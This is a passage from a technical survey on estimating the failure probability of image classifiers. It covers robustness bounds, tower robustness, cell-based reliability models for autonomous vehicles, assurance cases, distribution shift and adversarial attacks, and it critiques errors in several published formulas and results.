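Suppose we know that a share q of inputs has a p(x) of at most κ. Those inputs contribute at most q·κ to the overall failure probability λ. The others could fail every time, so they contribute at most 1 − q. Therefore

λ ≤ q·κ + (1 − q) = 1 − q·(1 − κ).

In the other direction, the Markov bound from the section on global results means that λ is at least κ·(1 − q).

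The two limits can be far apart. If we treat as exact ACE's estimate that 95.0% of inputs meet a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, λ could be anywhere between 0.00005% and 5.0%. A stricter tolerance raises the upper limit because fewer inputs meet it. At 10⁻¹⁵, the share is 73.5% and the upper limit is 26.5%.

A loose tolerance can be just as unhelpful. For the classifier on the interval, the worst-case robust share of 98% gives an upper limit of 2% on λ, which is actually 0.5%. At a tolerance of 10%, the share rises to 98.4%, but the upper limit rises to 11.4%, because every input counted as robust might now fail a tenth of the time. If we have the whole curve R(κ), we don't have to choose a tolerance, because λ is exactly the area between the curve and 1 as κ runs from 0 to 1.

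### Correcting for tests that pass by mistake

In practice, we know only which inputs passed a test. Mu and Lim deal with this in their work on tower robustness, the probability that a randomly perturbed random input gets the true label. This is 1 − λ with the true label as the reference. (The name comes from the tower law, another name for the law of total expectation.)

The methods test whether p(x), the probability that a random perturbation of image x gets a wrong label, is below a threshold κ. They count the wrong labels in a sample of perturbations, and the image passes if a count that low or lower would have a probability of at most α when p(x) equals κ. An image whose p(x) is above κ therefore passes by mistake with a probability of at most α.

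Let P be the probability that a random image passes, and q the share of images whose p(x) is at most κ. Even if every robust image passes, P can't be larger than q plus the mistaken passes:

P ≤ q + α·(1 − q).

Solving for q gives

q ≥ (P − α)/(1 − α),

and the limit on λ from the robust share then gives

tower robustness ≥ (1 − κ)·(P − α)/(1 − α).

We subtracted α from the share of smoothing certificates in the previous section for the same reason. Dividing by 1 − α makes the bound slightly tighter.

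Mu and Lim divide by 1 + α instead of 1 − α, where α is the rate of mistaken passes, because they make a sign error when solving for q. Their bound is still valid because it is lower than the correct one, but it is much lower than necessary when α is large. At their default setting, κ = α = 0.1, a network that passes on every image gets a bound of 73.6%, while the corrected formula gives 90%.

Their upper bound on tower robustness is less secure. It assumes that a robust image fails the test with probability at most α, but an image whose p(x) is just below κ nearly always fails. Mu and Lim's formula for the number of perturbations grows without limit as p(x) approaches κ, so no fixed number is enough for every image.

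P also has to be estimated. Suppose that 5% of images always fail, the others never do, and we test 10,000 random images with κ = α = 0.01. About 9,500 pass, which gives 95% confidence that P is at least 94.6%. Because κ and α are equal, the factors 1 − κ and 1 − α cancel. Tower robustness is therefore at least 94.6% − 1% = 93.6%, and the failure probability is at most 6.4%. Each passing image needs 459 perturbations without a failure, so the whole test takes over four million model runs. Perturbing each image once would take 10,000 runs, produce about 500 failures, and give an upper limit of 5.4% on the failure probability.

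The pass rate is more useful when some of the local results are proofs. Mu and Lim suggest testing only the images that a verifier can't prove robust. The images it does prove robust then count in full, because they need no allowance for κ or α.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 test images per dataset. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a network trained with CVaR had the highest lower bound, above 90.6% at a radius of 8 brightness levels out of 255. CVaR concentrates on the worst of the random perturbations. Training on PGD adversarial examples came second, just above 80%. The published formula never exceeds 73.6% at the default setting, so κ or α must have been smaller for the 90.6% result. Neither figure includes the sampling error in P, which would lower P by at most 1.2 points at 95% confidence with this many images. Because both figures are lower bounds,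 they don't prove that the CVaR network is more robust.

The exact test is sound, but the example Mu and Lim use to justify it contains a mistake. They count 2 failures in 30 perturbations and ask whether p(x) is at most 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that it is. An approximate method, the Agresti–Coull interval, gives a lower limit of 1.53% for p(x), and they claim that this wrongly passes the image because the limit is above 1%. But a lower limit above 1% is evidence that p(x) is too large. The image would pass only if the upper limit were below 1%, and it is about 19%, so both methods fail the image.

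### What each method assumes

| Method | Quantity | What the local results depend on | How the published figures treat the choice of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTRE (Ruan and colleagues) | Average safe radius, in pixels changed | A fine enough grid, and no label change away from the largest fall in score | They describe the tested images only |
| Robustness distributions (Bosman and colleagues) | Robust share at every radius, among correctly labelled inputs | A correct verifier; time-outs lower the curve | Significance tests and a log-normal fit that failed on 400 images |
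| GREAT Score (Li, Chen and Ho) | Average scaled margin | A Lipschitz constant of at most about 0.56 | A valid but very loose margin, for generated images only |
| gRoMA (Levy and colleagues) | Average probability of a stable score, for one class | Scores that follow a normal curve, after a transformation if necessary | Hoeffding's inequality with a range that assumes normal local results |
| ACE (Li, Zhao and colleagues) | Share of inputs with p(x) at most κ, for every κ | Well-mixed splitting samples and a straight-line relation between two estimates | Spread over repeated runs, for generated inputs only |
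| Tower robustness (Mu and Lim) | 1 − λ, with the true label as reference | Independent perturbations and an exact test | No allowance; a lower confidence limit on P supplies it |

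## How do local estimates become a failure probability for a system in use?

A system's operator needs to know how likely the model is to mislabel the next input in use. Averages over test or generated images estimate this probability only if those images resemble the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, built a reliability model that combines local results with an explicit estimate of the profile, and Dong and colleagues extended it in a 2023 journal paper. In this section, λ is the probability that the deep learning model mislabels an input drawn from the operational profile, judged by that input's own true label.

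### Error rates and weights

The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the input domain into cells small enough to contain only one class each.
2. Estimate each cell's weight w, the probability that the next input falls in it.
3. Estimate each cell's error rate p by running the classifier on random points in the cell and comparing its answers with the cell's true label.
4. Multiply each weight by its error rate and add up the results:

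λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ.

Step 1 relies on the class separation mentioned earlier. Yang and colleagues (2020), whom Zhao and colleagues cite, measured image datasets and found that images of different classes were at least 2r apart, where r was three to seven times the usual radius in robustness studies. A ball with a radius below r therefore can't contain two of those images from different classes, so one labelled image is enough to determine the label of its whole cell. The cell's astuteness is its robustness against this true label, and p measures how far the cell falls short of astuteness.

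For step 2, Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump over every recorded input and averages the bumps. A cell's weight is the height of the resulting surface at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's size. The method needs no labels, so a vehicle could collect the data by recording its camera feed.

Step 3 needs a true label even for cells that contain no data. In such a cell, the classifier labels random points, and its most frequent label counts as the true label. If a cell contains data from two classes despite the precautions, the model sets the cell's error rate to 1.

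### An example with two cells

Every weight and error rate is an estimate with its own variance. If all of them are independent, the variance of the estimate of λ is the sum, over all cells, of

p²·Var(w) + w²·Var(p) + Var(w)·Var(p).

Suppose there are only two cells, A and B. Of 100 recorded inputs, 90 fell in A and 10 in B. We test 400 random points in each cell, and the classifier mislabels 4 in A and 80 in B. The ± values are standard errors.

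| Cell | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to λ | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 1.0% ± 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.000020 |
| B | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 20.0% ± 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.000040 |

The estimate of λ is 2.9%, with a variance of 0.00006 and therefore a standard error of about 0.78%. Adding 1.96 standard errors gives an upper bound of 4.4% at 97.5% confidence, if the estimate follows a normal distribution. About 60% of the variance comes from the weights, so recording more inputs would reduce it more than testing more points.

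### Results in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues tested the model on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points in a square. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also created two similar tasks, one with sparse data and one with dense data.

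| Task | Test error | Estimate of λ | Published upper bound (97.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

λ is by definition the share of inputs from the operational profile that the network mislabels. If the test points come from that profile, as the model assumes of its data, the test error estimates the same quantity. But Zhao and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two columns as a sign that the networks are robust. On the Siemens challenge, the test error is 1.80%, almost four times the estimated λ of 0.489%. In a test set of 1,000 points, that error would mean 18 mistakes, and if λ were really 0.489%, the chance of 18 or more would be less than one in 100,000.

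The labels of empty cells probably explain part of the gap. Even 10,000 data points would leave at least 84% of the 62,500 cells empty. In an empty cell where the classifier is consistently wrong, every vote goes to the wrong label, so the estimated error rate is zero. For example, the classifier on the interval changes its label at 0.5, but the correct label changes at 0.6. If all the cells between 0.5 and 0.6 were empty, the model would estimate λ as about zero, while the true value is 10%. This explanation also fits the table, where the gap is largest for the sparse data and smallest for the dense data.

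Class separation is also doubtful here. The correct label must change somewhere in the square, so some cells contain both classes no matter how small they are, unless inputs never occur near the boundary. The estimated profile has no such gap, because its bumps are 50 cells wide and give weight to every cell near the boundary. Such a gap is more plausible for photographs.

### The published upper bound

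The upper bounds in the table are extremely close to the estimates. For the Siemens challenge, Zhao and colleagues list a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. That bound matches the mean plus 1.96 times the variance, but their formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.0088. The other two rows show the same pattern, and taking the square root would raise their bounds to about 1.56% and 0.80%. Dong and colleagues repeat all these figures unchanged.

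If the column headed "variance" actually lists standard errors, the bounds follow from the formula, but λ would then be known to within 0.1% of its value. Reaching a standard error of 0.000004 by counting mistakes on independent inputs would take about 300 million inputs. Such precision isn't credible for weights estimated from a dataset of ordinary size, so the published bounds are too low under either reading.

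Assuming that the weights are independent could produce a standard error that small. The weights add up to 1, so they can't vary independently. In the two-cell example, if A's weight is too high, B's is too low by the same amount. Allowing for this lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.78% to 0.75%, so the assumption does no real harm in that example.

Treating the errors in the cell weights as independent makes the result look far too precise when there are many small cells. When the bumps are 50 cells wide, the weights of neighbouring cells rise and fall together because they depend on almost the same data. Cutting cell B into 100 equal parts adds no information, but the formula then treats the errors in the 100 weights as largely cancelling, which shrinks the variance due to B's weight from 0.000036 to 0.00000036. The cells that matter most are often neighbours, because mistakes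 tend to cluster near the decision boundary.

The formula also fails when a cell has no observed mistakes, because it then gives that cell an error rate and a variance of zero. If neither of the two cells had produced a mistake in its 400 points, the upper bound on λ would be zero, yet two cells with true error rates of 0.1% would give this result in 45% of runs. The Clopper–Pearson method avoids the problem. With 400 points and no mistakes in each cell, it gives 95% confidence that both error rates are below 0.92%, so λ is also below 0.92% whatever the weights are.

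### From cells to photographs

An image domain has far too many cells to test, so Zhao and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can approximately reconstruct it. Each handwritten digit (from the MNIST dataset) became 8 numbers, and each small photograph (from CIFAR-10) became 16. They divided this compressed space into cells and tested only those with the most weight, the top 170,000 for digits and the top 23,000 for photographs. For each of these cells, they took sample images and used multilevel splitting to estimate the failure probability in the ball around each image.

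The estimates of λ were 3.7% for digits and 23.4% for photographs. Neither has a variance, so neither has a confidence level. The untested cells add further uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the profile and counting the rest as always wrong, which would add at most one percentage point. They don't report how much of the profile their top cells covered.

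Dong and colleagues replace the ranking with random sampling. They estimate the weight of every image in the dataset, choose images at random, estimate the failure probability within a ball around each, and take a weighted average. The ball's radius is 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Test error | λ, 2021 method | λ, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 3.7% | 0.047% |
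| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | – | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.3% | – | 9.7% |

For digits, the estimate is 77 times lower in the later paper than in the earlier one, although both list the same training and test errors. It is also 50 times lower than the test error on clean digits. One likely cause is that the weighted average counts frequency twice. If the dataset represents the operational profile, a random choice already picks common kinds of image more often, and multiplying by the weight then increases their influence again.

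The two-cell example shows the effect if the cells are equal in size and 90% of the dataset's images are in A. Random sampling already chooses A nine times as often as B, and the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply this ratio by nine again. A then counts for 98.8% of the total, and the estimate of λ drops from 2.9% to 1.2%. A plain average over the sampled images would be correct. Dong and colleagues also plot this average, as the result for a flat profile, and for digits it is much higher than the weighted one.

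Training images in the sample may also lower the figures. The adversarially trained network for photographs mislabels 16.3% of clean test images but supposedly only 9.7% of noisy inputs, even though noise rarely makes an image easier to label. The sample probably includes many training images, on which the network's error is only 0.13%.

For the ordinarily trained photograph network, the estimate is well above the test error because the balls contain images with uniform noise of up to 25 brightness levels out of 255, which recorded photographs don't have. The 31.5% estimate therefore applies to a camera that adds such noise to every picture.

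### The authors' own list of assumptions

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions and suggest how future work could relax or check them.

| Assumption | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The data show how far apart the classes are | Estimate the distance again as labelled data arrive, and redraw the cells |
| The dataset represents the operational profile | Build an unlabelled dataset from past operation, simulation and expert knowledge |
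| All inputs in a cell have the same true label | Count cells with mixed labels as always wrong |
| The classifier beats random guessing in every cell | Look for regions where it doesn't, and have people label them |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Use the distribution of natural changes, such as lighting |
| Weights and error rates are independent | Use Bayesian estimates that treat them jointly |
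| For images, the choice of balls is the main source of error | Use more reliable estimates of weights and error rates |

They concede that independence is "hard to justify in practice", but doubt that any other model achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. If the operator can collect independent, labelled inputs from actual use, a plain test achieves that rigour with weaker assumptions, because the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't depend on cells, class separation or a vote.

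The cell model is more useful when labels are expensive but unlabelled recordings are easy to collect. It also lets an operator recalculate λ for a different profile without repeating the local tests. To do this safely, the model would need to bound the error rates in a way that allows for unseen mistakes, and to treat the errors in the weights jointly.

### From a wrong label to a failed mission

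A misclassification rate per input must still be converted into a failure rate for a vehicle. Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. The measure for the first kind is the probability of failure per demand, and for the second it is the number of failures per hour.

For a camera, converting λ into failures per hour depends on what counts as an input. At 30 frames a second, a λ of 0.5% would mean 540 mislabelled frames an hour, but the mistakes would come in runs because consecutive frames are nearly identical. Dong and colleagues instead count one input per object, the frame in which the object first becomes large enough to recognise. At the same λ, a vehicle that meets 20 objects an hour would misclassify one about every ten hours.

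Many of these mistakes are harmless. Mistaking a green light for red mostly causes delay, while mistaking red for green is dangerous. To find the dangerous mistakes, Dong and colleagues first consider what would happen if each piece of data passed between a system's components were late, wrong or missing. They then arrange the results in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident.

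The main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. If the vehicle misclassifies an object, its path planner can receive wrong information and steer it too close to the equipment. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the accident, the probability of the accident is at most the sum of the failure probabilities. If two failures must happen together, the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, provided that the failures are independent.

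This last condition often fails for deep learning. Suppose a vehicle has two camera-based classifiers, with failure probabilities of 0.5% and 1%, and an accident requires both to fail. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.005% of objects. But suppose 2% of objects appear in murky water, where the classifiers fail 20% and 40% of the time, which accounts for most of their failures. Both then fail on 0.16% of all objects, 32 times the rate under independence.

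Engineers can also use the tree in reverse, starting from a tolerable accident rate and working out how small λ must be. Dong and colleagues propose the record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark for the underwater vehicle, but note that little data exists. They don't use the tree to calculate an accident probability from a measured λ. Zhao lists full case studies of this kind among the field's open problems.

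### The two vehicles

Dong and colleagues tested the underwater vehicle in simulation. Its detector, YOLOv3, had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the cage where the vehicle docks. They compressed each image from 196,608 numbers to 8 and tested balls with a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated misclassification rate but also reduced the detector's average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. (Average precision is 1 for a detector that finds every object and makes no false detections.) The drop was larger for the docking cage, from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the mission ends with docking.

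The other study used a real ground vehicle and five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness can be too small to offset such a loss, leaving the vehicle less reliable.

Both studies deal only with classification. A detector also has to locate an object, notice it in time and keep track of it. Dong and colleagues leave the failure rates of these functions to future work.

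### Splitting use into situations

The murky-water example suggests giving each situation its own failure rate. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, do this for situations people can describe, such as rain at night with little wind. They object to the usual practice of estimating a single failure probability from field data, because a single figure can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Their calculation has the same form as the cell model but uses a few situations instead of thousands of cells.

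For each situation, Herd and colleagues use Subjective Logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With s safe outcomes and f failures, and their usual setting for a yes-or-no claim, these are

belief = s/(s + f + 2), disbelief = f/(s + f + 2), uncertainty = 2/(s + f + 2).

Suppose a detector was tested 990 times on clear days and 10 times on rainy nights and never failed. Uncertainty is 0.2% for clear days and 17% for rainy nights. If the prior treats success and failure as equally likely, half of the uncertainty counts as failure, so the expected failure rates are 0.1% and 8.3%. If actual use is 90% clear days and 10% rainy nights, the weighted average is 0.92%, whereas pooling all 1,000 outcomes would give 0.1%.

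The 8.3% comes entirely from the prior, because no failures occurred. It shows where evidence is missing but doesn't measure how often the detector fails on rainy nights.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of pedestrians and other road users, and report that it revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data. But the method makes its own independence assumption, because it calculates how often a situation occurs by multiplying the probabilities of its conditions. If rain and high wind each occur 20% of the time, this gives 4% for both together, but in a region where they always occur together, the true figure is 20%.

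### Confidence in the argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with claims at the top and evidence at the bottom. In the template by Dong and colleagues, a bound on λ supports one claim, and each assumption of the cell model becomes a further claim that needs justification. The bound's confidence level covers only sampling error, so the case also needs a way to express doubt about the assumptions.

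*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a stricter form of assurance case, in which the claims at each step should logically imply the claim above. One way to calculate confidence in such a case is to add up the doubts, as in the union bound. If we are 95% sure of each of the seven assumptions and have a bound at 95% confidence, the total doubt is 8 × 5% = 40%, which leaves 60% confidence in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that this method quickly reduces confidence to zero in large arguments, and that Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments. Each adjustment needs its own justification, such as evidence that two tests work in different ways.

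*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses Subjective Logic at every step, which keeps missing evidence separate from evidence against a claim, up to and including the top-level claim. This makes an assurance case easier to update after the model is retrained, but the initial estimates must still be obtained separately.

### How much testing can show

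*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why tests alone can't support the strictest claims. A commercial aircraft is allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. Testing would therefore take around 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies of the system running in parallel, it would take more than a century.

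Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the amount of testing needed by including earlier confidence in the design. Suppose engineers examine how a system works and become 95% confident that it contains no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure then make another 10n hours without one likely. We can check this by assuming the worst possible failure rate for a faulty system, which still leaves at least a 96% chance of 10n further hours without a failure. Most of that 96% comes from the prior, which guarantees 95% without any tests.

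A prior of 95% confidence that a network has no faults can't be justified for the networks in this section. A classifier that mislabels 1.8% of its test points certainly has faults, and nobody understands how such classifiers work well enough to have that confidence in even a better one.

Bloomfield and Rushby think direct testing could in principle support a claim such as one failure in 1,000 demands, but that it would be difficult. The tests must sample the operational profile accurately, the method for judging each answer must be correct, and future use must resemble the past. These are also the main difficulties of the cell model.

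### What standards ask for

Zhao names two safety standards, IEC 61508 for industrial systems and DO-178C for aircraft software, which both base their requirements on how dangerous a failure would be. Dong and colleagues wrote that existing safety standards can't be applied to systems with learned components and that revisions were under way.

Newer documents deal with neural networks directly. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to choose and use formal methods to prove robustness properties, so it concerns the proofs in the earlier sections more than the estimates of λ. In the second issue of its machine learning guidance, a non-binding concept paper from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to verify that the trained model is stable and robust.

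An aircraft can be unsafe even if a deep learning model in it is robust. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines software only as part of them.

### Should the model's failure rate count at all?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that robustness checks, like other tests that treat a network as a black box, "deliver very low confidence". In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they recommend treating learned components as untrusted and surrounding them with guards, so that the safety argument rests mainly on the guards. A guard is a separate program that checks each output and intervenes if it is unsafe.

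Dong and colleagues agree that safety is a property of the whole system. The disagreement is about how much to rely on a measured λ. A guard reduces the reliability the classifier needs, perhaps to a level that tests can support. If the classifier fails once in 1,000 demands and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those failures, a dangerous output gets through once in a million demands.

But the guard's failure probability has to hold on the inputs where the classifier fails, and those may be hard for the guard too. Testing can show with 95% confidence that the guard misses at most one in 1,000 of these failures if it catches all of 2,995 classifier failures. Collecting that many takes about three million demands, as many as it would take to test the whole system for a failure rate of one in a million. The guard saves effort only if engineers can establish its reliability in another way, for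 example by proving that a simple program always keeps a vehicle a certain distance from any obstacle on its map.

Such a proof relies on the map being right. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need machine learning to see other vehicles. The guard then has its own misclassification rate, and the safety case needs an estimate of that rate in situations where the first model fails.

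## What happens to the estimates when inputs change or are chosen by an attacker?

Every bound on the overall failure probability λ applies to one input distribution, and its confidence level assumes that the test inputs are independent draws from that distribution. In use, the mix of inputs can change, or a new camera can alter every image slightly. A weaker bound on λ still holds after modest changes of this kind. The bound guarantees much less against an attacker, who doesn't draw inputs at random.

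### When some inputs become more common

Suppose no input becomes more than ρ times as likely as it was during testing. Each input's contribution to λ then grows at most ρ-fold, so

new λ ≤ ρ · old λ.

For example, if foggy roads at night rise from 2% of inputs to 10%, ρ is 5, and a λ of 0.1% can grow to at most 0.5%. It reaches 0.5% only if all the failures happen on those roads.

The new λ is highest when all the probability moves to the most fragile 1/ρ of the inputs, and it then equals their average p(x). For the classifier on the interval, whose original λ is 0.5%, with a ρ of 100, these are the 1% of inputs closest to the boundary. Their average p(x) is 37.5%, while the simple bound gives 50%.

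If we know ρ, the confidence level of a bound on λ carries over unchanged. An estimated ρ needs its own allowance for error.

Conditions that never occurred in testing have no finite ρ. If they supply a share w of the inputs, the model could fail on all of these, and the best general bound is

new λ ≤ (1 − w) · old λ + w.

With w = 20% and an old λ of 0.001, the bound is 0.2008. More testing under the old conditions would hardly help, because even an old λ of zero leaves a bound of 0.2. Testing 59 inputs from the new conditions without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 5%, which would lower the overall bound to about 0.011.

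### When every input moves a little

A new camera may change every image slightly without changing which scenes occur. Suppose each input can move by up to ε and keeps its original reference label. Many different distributions can result, and the highest average loss among them has an exact value:

worst average loss after the shift = average of the worst loss in each input's ball.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes the same result. One allowed shift moves every input to the worst point in its ball, so the left side is at least as large as the right. No allowed shift can increase the loss more, because each one keeps every input within its ball.

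If the loss is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise, the right side equals 1 − q, the share of inputs with an adversarial example in their ball. The robust share q therefore gives the exact failure rate under the most harmful shift of this size. On the interval, with ε = 0.01, that rate is 2%.

Local proofs give the same kind of guarantee for real networks. One network from the section on local proofs was provably robust and correct on 66.0% of its test images at a radius of 2 brightness levels out of 255. A camera change that shifts each pixel by at most 2 levels therefore cannot make it fail on more than 34% of those images.

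The equality holds only if there is a limit on how far each input can move. If only the average movement is limited, a shift can leave most inputs alone and move a few a long way. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) studies both kinds of limit. On the interval, the inputs within 0.1 of the boundary make up 20% of the total and are 0.05 from it on average, so an average movement of 0.01 over all inputs is enough to push them all across. The worst failure rate is then 20%, compared with 2% when each input can move at most 0.01.

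Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound the damage when the average movement is at most μ. For any distance R,

new failure rate ≤ share of inputs with a failure within R + μ/R.

If the inputs move by a mean distance μ, then by Markov's inequality at most a share μ/R of them move further than R. The rest can fail only if there is a failure within R of where they started. On the interval with μ = 0.01, the best R is about 0.07, which gives an upper bound of 28%, compared with the true worst case of 20%.

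In an example, Campi and colleagues draw 500 random points in a disk of radius 1 and enclose them in the smallest convex shape. If new points come from a distribution that has moved by 0.001 on average, then with 99.9% confidence, at most 20.9% of them fall outside the shape. The most harmful shift they constructed put 11.8% outside.

The bound is much less useful for photographs, because verifiers can handle only very small radii. With R equal to 2 brightness levels, an average movement of 1 level adds 50 percentage points. The average movement has to stay below 0.02 levels to add no more than one point.

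### Dependent samples and reused test sets

Even without any shift, the stated confidence can be wrong if the test inputs aren't independent. Suppose a test set has 3,000 video frames, 30 from each of 100 scenes, and the model makes no mistakes. Treating the frames as independent gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the frames from each scene are so similar that the model always gets all of them right or all of them wrong, the test contains only 100 independent results, and the correct bound is 3%. Choosing one frame at random from each scene restores the exact bound, provided the scenes are independent draws.

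Near-duplicates of training images in the test set can also inflate the estimate. The network trained on adversarial examples, described earlier, kept 67.3% accuracy under attack on training images and 40.1% on test images. If a tenth of the test images were near-copies of training images, and the network classified them as accurately as the training images, the measured test accuracy under attack would be 42.8%, which is 2.7 points too high.

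Reusing one test set creates more chances of a false pass. In the test from the first section, 299 inputs without a failure give 95% confidence that λ is at most 1%. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a λ just above 1%. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64% if each version gets a fresh test set. If they share a test set, the union bound on that chance is about 20 × 5% = 100%, which is too high to give a useful guarantee.

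Campi and colleagues face this problem when they try 30 values of R on one sample and keep the best bound. They apply the correction we used for smoothing certificates, allowing each value a thirtieth of the total error probability. The same correction allows each of the 20 versions an error probability of 0.25%, which raises the number of failure-free inputs needed from 299 to 597.

This correction is valid if the developers fix all 20 versions in advance. It is also valid if they learn only that a version failed before building the next one, and stop at the first pass, because the test inputs then don't influence what they build. But it is not valid once they look at the failed inputs. A developer who adds all 597 inputs to the training data may get a model that passes every time, whatever its λ.

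### An attacker's search

An attacker needs only one failure and can keep trying. If each attempt is a fresh random input with a random perturbation, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

At λ = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 blind attempts and 95% in 2,995. To keep that chance below 1% over a million attempts, λ would have to be about one in 100 million.

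If an attacker has to perturb one particular input, their chance of success depends on that input's p(x) rather than on λ. Suppose λ is 0.001. If 0.1% of inputs always fail and the rest never do, 1,000 attempts succeed on only 0.1% of targets. If every input has a p(x) of 0.1%, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success on any given target.

Attackers can do much better than guessing at random. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with standard training failed on 2.4% of random perturbations of photographs that it labelled correctly. Ten random attempts on each of those photographs would therefore succeed for at most 24% of them. Ten steps of PGD left only 0.01% of all test photographs correctly labelled.

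PGD needs the network's gradients, but keeping the network secret may not prevent an attack. Campi and colleagues cite evidence that models with different architectures and training data often mislabel the same adversarial examples, so an attacker could create these examples on a substitute model.

### Training against noise and training against attacks

Zhang and colleagues' *PRBench* (November 2025) compares models trained to withstand random noise with models trained to withstand attacks, across seven image datasets and ten architectures. The attacks include AutoAttack, a strong combination of several methods. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network labels correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack column counts all test images.

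| Training | Correct without perturbation | Correct under noise, radius 0.03 | Correct under noise, radius 0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the random noise (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial examples | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial examples from large fragile areas (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

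Training on noise gives no protection against AutoAttack, but training on adversarial examples also improves the scores under noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides robustness to noise without extra training for it. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods for noise.

The noise columns favour adversarial training because they leave out mislabelled images. When we count all test images, noise training is ahead at both radii for the largest model in the benchmark, a transformer with 307 million parameters. At 0.03 it keeps about 98% of images correct, compared with 87% for PGD training, and at 0.12 the figures are 89% and 86%. But under AutoAttack, the noise-trained transformer scores 0.0% and the PGD-trained one scores 43.1%.

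The CVaR network also shows why the choice of attack matters. It classified 33.5% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under another attack, C&W, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness.

### Does label uncertainty cap robustness?

Every network in the table correctly classifies fewer than half the images under AutoAttack. This may be partly because some photographs have no single correct label. Zhang and Sun (2024) point out in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of CIFAR-10 images. They argue that this uncertainty caps the share of inputs on which any classifier can be both robust and correct.

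No classifier's worst-case score can exceed the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs, because a classifier that is correct throughout an input's ball is also correct under random noise within it. Noise makes the classes overlap more, which lowers that accuracy. On Chan, a synthetic dataset with two classes, noise raises the smallest possible error from 5.4% to 9.7%, so no classifier can be robust and correct on more than 90.3% of inputs.

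Zhang and Sun publish much lower caps because they also subtract inputs close to the boundary between the most likely labels. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2 brightness levels, they estimate a cap of 67.49%. The best certified result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

This further step assumes that every classifier puts its boundary in the same place, which the results for Chan contradict. Zhang and Sun certify 32.35% of inputs for Chan and report caps at most 7.1 points above the certified results, so the cap for Chan is below 40%. But a classifier that always returns the more common label is perfectly robust and correct on at least half of the inputs. The 67.49% is therefore an estimate for one placement of the boundary, not a limit on all classifiers. It also relies on kernel density estimation, which is very unreliable for images of 3,072 numbers.

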